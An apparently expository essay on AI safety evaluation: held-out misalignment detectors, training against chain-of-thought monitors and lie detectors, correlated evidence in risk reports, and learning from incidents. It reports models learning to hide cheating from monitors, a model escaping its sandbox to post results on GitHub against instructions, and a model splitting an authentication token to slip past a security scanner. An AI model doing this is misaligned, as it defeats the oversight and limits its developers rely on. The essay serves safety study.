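MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, imagines developers with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce a good model. Their detector passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. It is also easy to get around, because every bad model that fails is a small parameter change away from a bad model that passes.

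If the developers penalise the model during training for failing the detector, MacDermott expects that small change, so the chance of a good model stays at about 10%. Suppose they instead save the detector for the end, discard any model that fails, and train another from a random idea on the list. Then 9% of attempts produce a good model that passes (10% × 90%) and 9% produce a bad model that passes (90% × 10%), so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being good. This figure follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% chance after training against the detector is a judgement about how training would behave.

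The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works well, unless a poster has announced the sentence in advance, because then anyone can look up the translation.

MacDermott accepts that the argument is much weaker if good models are rare and detectors are poor. Suppose 1% of ideas produce a good model, and the detector passes 90% of good models and 45% of bad ones. The developers would probably have a passing model within three attempts, but it would have only about a 2% chance of being good. Raising that chance to 50% would require good models to be 99 times as likely to pass as bad ones. Two detectors that were each 10 times as likely to pass a good model as a bad one would be enough, but only if they erred independently.

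### What leaks when developers try again

In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so developers need between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being good however many they discard before it, because each attempt is an independent draw from the same list. Real attempts are less independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the same people often think up all the ideas, and that one misconception could spoil every one of them.

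Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that a fifth of their ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. Each idea still has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. But if nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only a 21% chance of being good, because nine failures in a row are about six times as likely if none of the ideas work as if a fifth do. Even if none of the ideas work, the developers have a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass in ten attempts.

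Information also leaks when developers look at why a model failed and adjust the next attempt in response. Some adjustments fix the underlying fault, but others fix only the cases in the check. Suppose that after each failure the next bad model is ten percentage points more likely to pass, and that everything else stays as in MacDermott's example.

| Attempt | Bad models that pass | a/b | Chance that a passing model is good |
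|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 10% |

By the ninth attempt, the developers have in effect trained on the check by hand. How quickly this happens in practice has to be measured. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, but argues that overfitting to validation data has been far less of a problem than overfitting to training data.

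Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 variables pass that test by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out set.

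In the held-out set, each variable is shifted toward the correct answer by only about 0.015 standard deviations, but the classifier adds up 500 of them. This shifts its total by 500 × 0.015, or 7.5, while the total's random variation has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. That shift of a third of a standard deviation makes the classifier right 63% of the time.

Previously, the only known safe remedy was to collect a new held-out set each time an analysis depended on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues devised an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts reuse one held-out set. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget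 runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. When the researchers gave 20 variables a real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Revealing so little works because k yes-or-no answers can form at most 2ᵏ sequences, so they can lead the analyst to at most 2ᵏ models. Suppose a held-out set has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the analyst about any one model chosen in advance. After ten answers, the chance that it misleads the analyst about the model they end up with is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in 1,000. An AI developer could apply this by having a separate team run the held-out check and report only a pass or a fail. But the engineers who have to repair the model will want details, and every detail they receive makes later results from the check less reliable.

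### Holding out whole requirements

Thresholdout protects against learning the particular examples in a check, but a model can also learn the kind of check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, therefore propose holding out whole requirements as well as examples. Each requirement has its own scoring rule, range of situations and pass mark. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid rare hazards. The hidden benchmarks in the study of automated researchers were a small version of this idea.

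If developers draw new requirements at random and the model passes them all, they can put an upper bound on the share of requirements it violates. If the scores are exact, 60 passes give 95% confidence that this share is at most 5%, by the 3/n rule. Real scores come from a limited number of examples, so a violation can go unnoticed by chance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's procedure allows for this by using twice as many requirements. With 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, it can show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of requirements have scores more than 0.1 below the pass mark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

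The developers have to freeze the model before this evaluation begins. If they use the results to change the model or to choose between several models, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require either a new independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

### The dispute over training on detectors

Some writers think developers should never train on a detector that reads a model's internal activity or its written reasoning, commonly called its "chain of thought" (CoT). *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the dispute, quotes a 2022 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that penalising bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique", because it hides what developers most need to see. John Wentworth objects even to training on ratings of a model's outputs,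 an objection that would rule out most current post-training.

Two experiments support this worry. In an OpenAI study described in the overview, a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating kept cheating but revealed less of it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which the score of one monitor used in training fell to its minimum while every run still cheated, so the low score was no evidence of good behaviour.

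Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all alignment training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, and that only research can show whether internal activity is a special case. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn reward, so a detector that can be fooled may still be good enough if behaving well is easier to learn than fooling it. Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the detector as the model changes, since these could leave a model that no similar tool can read. After training on a fixed detector, developers can probably build a new one.

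Bronson Schoen argues in a comment on Nanda's post that it is essential to keep one detector out of training. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still examine its written reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still examine its internal activity. If they also train on the internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing left to examine. Nanda replies that there are many ways to read internal activity, and that one tool may break while others keep working.

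The reply to MacDermott argues that training on a check can be worthwhile even if it ruins the check. Suppose training lowers a/b from 9 to 1.5 but raises the share of good models from 10% to 50%. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% if the check is used only for validation. If the share of good models rises only to 20%, the chance is 27%. More models would pass in both cases, so the developers would need another check to tell which case they were in. Discarding models is also expensive. At the reply's figure of $10 billion per training run, MacDermott's five or six attempts would cost more than $50 billion.

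Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and used 5% of them to train a detector on the internal activity of a small Llama model. Simulated raters then labelled the rest. The raters preferred the lie 73% of the time when the detector missed it and about 5% of the time when the detector flagged it. Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels and measured how often the models lied in new conversations.

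The detector's accuracy mattered most when the model learned by trying out its own answers. Models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, while a model whose detector caught 95% lied in 8%. If the misses had been random, the raters would have favoured lying overall only when the detector caught less than about a third of lies. One model lied in 93% of its answers although its detector had caught 57% of the lies in the labelled data, which suggests that the misses were consistent enough for the model to learn them.

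Strong regularisation, in the form of a large KL penalty for moving away from the original model, also helped, as that model was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero, while a small one left it at around 90%. The third condition was off-policy training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because they had little chance to learn which of their own lies the detector would miss.

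These results come from one dataset, simulated raters and an unusually clear definition of a lie as an answer that contradicts the earlier conversation. Larger models may learn from fewer missed lies, and developers now tend to use small KL penalties when training reasoning models. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and also monitoring the model with held-out tools in case it has adapted to the detector.

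Using several different detectors may also help. The overview describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to evade monitors. Reasoning helped the model evade either an output monitor or a reasoning monitor, but not both at once. In another study it cites, training on written reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring when that training conflicted with the reward for the model's outputs. The case for a total ban therefore looks overstated, but the favourable experiments all relied on an independent way to tell whether the model had improved.

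### After a held-out check fails

The quickest response to a failed check is to train the model on the cases it failed, but if the model passes those cases afterward, that proves very little. New cases of the same kind can show whether the fix works beyond the original examples, but not whether the model now fails in a way that this kind of check misses.

Targeted retraining weakens a check as evidence less if it corrects the cause of the failure instead of optimizing the check's score. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay that proposes repeated alignment audits, recommends finding the cause by reading the training records and testing earlier versions of the model. The remedy might be to redesign a reward that encouraged cheating, or to remove a batch of badly labelled data. The check's score never enters the loss, so a later pass keeps more of its value as evidence, although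 the check did influence the choice of remedy.

The essay then has developers go back as far as necessary through the later stages of training and try again. *V&V takes on pacing the frontier*, by an engineer who spent decades verifying computer chips and self-driving cars, calls a similar procedure a "rewind-fix-check loop". Starting from an earlier checkpoint, or saved version of the model, discards everything the model learned afterwards, including any tendency to fail in situations the check doesn't cover. But developers can judge the checkpoint only by their earlier checks, and any fault in it that those checks missed will survive the restart. Retraining can also be slow and expensive.

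Each restart also selects for models that pass the checks. The Anthropic essay suggests that developers with a full set of excellent and varied checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three checks, even a handful of repetitions could mislead them. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, not measurements.

Developers can also move the check into training and build a new one to replace it. This gives them a training signal, but they can't compare the new check's scores with the old ones unless they also run the new check on earlier models. Running it on the model that failed is especially useful, because if that model passes, the new check can't detect the failure that prompted it. The verification engineer recommends turning each failure into a wider family of tests that vary the circumstances, and keeping a record of what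 nobody has checked.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should probably not deploy a model at all if a check catches it scheming against them. Training the behavior away is easier to justify when the model does careless work or cheats on tasks, because a failed attempt is less likely to leave a model that deliberately hides its aims.

### Blind spots shared with the training checks

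Keeping a check out of training doesn't make it independent of the checks used in training. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025 was separate from training, but it measured what users liked, as did the thumbs-up reward used in training. A good result therefore added very little evidence that the reward had worked as intended.

A model has usually passed the training checks before developers run a held-out check, so they need to know how well the held-out check separates good models from bad ones among models that have already passed. Suppose the training checks eliminate 90 out of 100 bad models, and the held-out check also catches 90% of bad models overall. If the checks' misses are independent, the held-out check will catch about nine of the remaining ten. If both miss the same ten, it will catch none of them, and a pass will leave the odds that a model is bad unchanged. Testing the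 held-out check on a random selection of bad models would show a 90% catch rate in either case.

Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that combining safety monitors didn't help much because they missed the same kind of harmful request. A model that recognises when it is being tested might also pass every check, including those kept out of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee covers only the collection of requirements from which the developers draw, so a requirement nobody has thought of will be missing from both the training set and the held-out set.

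## Judging overall safety when some failures are unknown

Before a model's release, somebody has to turn many separate results, each with gaps, into a single decision. Bowkis and colleagues call the outcome an overall safety assessment, which they define as an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. It can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is sound, if people misjudge how the studies depend on one another.

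### Ten tests that share an assumption

If a safe model passes every test and an unsafe one has an even chance of passing each, independently of the others, then each pass halves the odds that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model would pass ten tests in a row with probability 1/2¹⁰, so ten passes reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. Developers who began at even odds would end with about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

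Now let all ten tests rest on one assumption, such as that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case an unsafe model would pass everything. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101.

The odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 1/0.101, or about 9.9, so the developers now put the probability that it is unsafe at 9%.

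| Tests passed | Independent tests | 10% chance of a false shared assumption | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10.0 | 100 |

The table gives the factor by which the odds fall. With a 10% chance of a false assumption, the second ten tests barely increase this factor, and no number of tests can raise it above 10. If the model is unsafe despite passing ten tests, there is a 99% chance that the assumption was false. The developers would do better to investigate the assumption or use tests that rely on different ones. Passing five tests that depend on one assumption and five that depend on another lowers the odds by a factor of about 61, if each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false.

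Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten research papers each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

They trace such correlations to three sources. AI agents that do the research share weights, training data and reward models; human reviewers share biases; and studies share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others are unknown. Comparing studies two at a time can also miss a dependence. For example, an unsafe model might pass each of three tests half the time. The first two tests are independent, and the model passes the third exactly when its results on the first two match. Any two of these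 tests are independent, yet the model passes all three a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

The links can also change from one model to the next. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, every study that set this possibility aside becomes unreliable at once.

Basing the assessment on a few key studies can simplify the problem, but somebody has to choose them, and if an AI agent does, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which arrows show which claims depend on which. In the example above, the shared assumption would appear once, with arrows to all ten tests, so nobody could accidentally count the tests as independent. But an assumption that nobody has thought of would be missing from the diagram and would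 still distort the result.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. This is one of eight claims in the report's section on misalignment, and it rests on four arguments, which concern earlier Anthropic models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the particular training that the new models received, and the results of the company's alignment assessment. From each argument alone, the report concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

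Four moderate arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they don't fail together. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have recognised severe misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment depends on much the same ability. A kind of misalignment that Anthropic can't recognise could therefore weaken both arguments. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that models may recognise that they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

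In October, the outside evaluator METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

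METR's best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. But METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

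They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would usually give a low estimate even when the risk was high, the finding of low risk is only weak evidence. Nobody has measured how often any company's risk report would miss a high risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could without planting dangerous misalignment in a model and running the whole process on it.

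METR had once before agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

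In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) pointed out that the alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and took this as a sign that other misbehaviour might remain undetected. In the March version of the review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record of use is helpful evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

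### Arguments that limit harm

The total risk from a model has two parts:

total risk = risk from listed failures + risk from unlisted failures.

Tests for particular failures can reduce the risk from known failures or show that it is small, but they provide little evidence about the risk from unknown ones. METR's argument from limited capabilities covers both, because a model that could not cause a catastrophe if it tried is unlikely to cause one through a failure that nobody has described. Safeguards that restrict what a model can access also cover both, because they apply whatever the model's reasons for seeking access.

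The risk of catastrophe is at most c × s, where c is the probability that the model is capable of causing one and s is the probability that the safeguards would fail to stop a model with that capability. This limit holds however many unknown failures there are. If c is 5% and s is 20%, the risk is at most 1%.

The safeguards' record so far is a poor basis for estimating s, because it comes mostly from weaker models. A model capable of causing a catastrophe is also more likely to get past the safeguards, so the aggregation problem applies to capability and containment too. If s is really 80% for such a model, the limit rises to 4%.

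OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from the long-running model whose internal use the company paused. The model was trying to improve the training of a small language model in a public competition, and it had been instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The competition's rules required entrants to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a vulnerability in the sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had run into the same barrier and given up, so their record would have been a poor guide to whether the sandbox could contain this one.

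Anthropic's eight claims include arguments of both kinds. In some, the company argues that misalignment is absent or would do little harm, and in others that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident in its safeguards where it knows less about the failure. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known, or is unknown but appears only in certain contexts. When the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, it considers mitigation "somewhat likely".

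An argument that limits harm still needs a list of the ways serious harm could come about, and Anthropic separately claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Such a list is probably easier to complete than a list of failures. A model can misbehave in countless ways, but many routes to a catastrophe require the same few things, such as the model's own weights, control over important computers or a great deal of money. Developers can protect these without knowing why a model might seek them. They can also make mistakes in doing so, as when a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models the internet access that made the four intrusions possible.

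An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding once models become capable enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, already relied partly on limited capabilities, and accepted that some misaligned reasoning could escape Anthropic's evaluations. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that the company also rated the risk from automated research "low" with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. When models score near the top of a test, the test can no longer show that their capabilities are below a dangerous level.

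In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since a warning threshold should be reached well before the danger, but they make the same argument for low risk harder to apply to later models.

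Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk from AI even a few months ahead, because AI systems that speed up AI research might suddenly produce far more capable ones. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

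### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Car makers have an international standard for a milder version of this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. For example, an emergency braking system with no faults might still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

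ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm by testing | No action needed, though exploration may reveal them |
| Hazardous | Improve the design or restrict its use, then test again | Search by simulation and long test drives, and monitor cars after sale |

The manufacturer tries to shrink both hazardous groups. When a search finds an unknown hazardous scenario, the scenario becomes known and engineers can deal with it directly. The standard requires the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, judged against criteria that the manufacturer has set and justified. It does not require proof that no unknown hazards are left, because such proof would be impossible.

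The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to cover roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than that average. Manufacturers therefore have to combine road tests with simulation and evidence about smaller, more frequent events. AI developers could borrow a good deal from this approach, especially deciding in advance how much residual risk is acceptable and planning separately for hazards they have not yet identified.

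The comparison with automated driving works best for a model with a narrow job, such as sorting invoices. A manufacturer can restrict an automated driving system to motorways in good weather, but users can ask a general chatbot for anything, and an agent with internet access can encounter almost any situation. Human drivers' accident rate provides a benchmark for automated driving, but there is no equivalent for judging whether an AI system will undermine its developers' control. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a driving hazard such as fog is unaffected by being observed.

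Most importantly, the standard depends on people noticing hazards. A car crash is hard to miss, and even the worst one harms a limited number of people, so a manufacturer can collect accident reports, estimate a rate and recall the cars. People don't report a convincing error because they don't notice it. An average rate per mile or per query is also of little use for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because nobody would be able to collect data for the next version afterward.

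### Learning from incidents

Many developers expect to handle unknown failures much as car makers do, by releasing systems gradually and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI argues for this approach on the grounds that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its experience with a long-running model is probably the best-documented example of the approach working.

In one incident, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole string. Each step could look acceptable by itself,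 and OpenAI had built its controls to check one action at a time.

OpenAI built evaluations from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, because it had found that its models got worse at remembering them over long runs. It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. Then it restored limited access.

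To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm because it happened to time out before it could run. Rating severity by outcome can make a near miss like this look like a minor lapse.

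Tests built from past incidents may still miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the finding depends on the monitor detecting new forms of circumvention.

### When iteration fails

John Wentworth's 2022 essay "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" starts from the same observation as OpenAI, that people are good at building something, seeing what breaks and trying again. If this process works for AI, Wentworth reasons, things will probably turn out well. He concludes that disaster happens mostly in worlds where the process fails, so research should concentrate on those. It might fail because capabilities jump so quickly that the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, or because a system hides its problems. It can also fail without any deception, when people don't know what to look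 for. This last possibility is part of Wentworth's objection to training on people's ratings.

Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of science. Repeated testing has corrected many errors in physics, where hypotheses are fairly easy to test, but has worked less well in psychology, where they are harder to test. They expect it to work even less well for the alignment of very capable systems, because an error in the safety assessment might be discovered only through the damage it causes.

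A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Each time a given kind of failure occurs, let v be the probability that somebody notices it while the harm is still small, and c the probability that it causes a catastrophe. If developers always fix a failure once they notice it, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

c / (c + v).

If one in ten occurrences of a failure gets noticed and one in 1,000 is catastrophic, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first warning is about 1%. If only one in 10,000 gets noticed, the chance is 91%. The risk depends on how visible a failure is compared with how dangerous it is, so even a very rare catastrophe can come first if warnings are rarer. It also grows with the number of kinds of failure. With 50 separate kinds, each with a 1% chance that the catastrophe comes first, the chance that this happens for at least one is about 39%.

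The case for iteration therefore depends on serious failures having smaller, visible forerunners. The failures in OpenAI's incidents did have them. The model wrote openly, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around the scanner. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies mainly to later systems, and it depends on the forerunners disappearing because the systems have learned to conceal their aims, no longer reason in readable text, or act in ways people cannot understand. A scheming system that waited until it was likely to succeed would deliberately bring v close to zero.

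People have noticed some failures much faster than others. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery at once, but Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about seven months to find one of the four intrusions. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company also missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, and the gap led it to revise its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. None of these failures was a catastrophe, and users were in a position to object only to the first. These cases suggest that v is high for failures that annoy customers and can be much lower for others.

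Iteration also works only if the damage can be reversed, or is at least small enough to absorb. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive records in the competition cite it. One of those records came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. The leaked information in this case was a useful training trick, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back something dangerous.

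Finally, a fix has to remove the cause of a failure, not just the sign by which people noticed it, as is also true after a failed held-out check. Otherwise each round of repairs lowers v for the failures that remain, and the record improves without the risk falling.

Other developers can also learn from an incident, but only if they hear about it in enough detail. Otherwise, a failure that one company has found and fixed may remain unknown to others. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' system cards and risk reports, but that these seldom include enough practical detail to be as useful as they could be. Companies find it legally and socially awkward to share such details in private, so publication is the main way they learn from one another.
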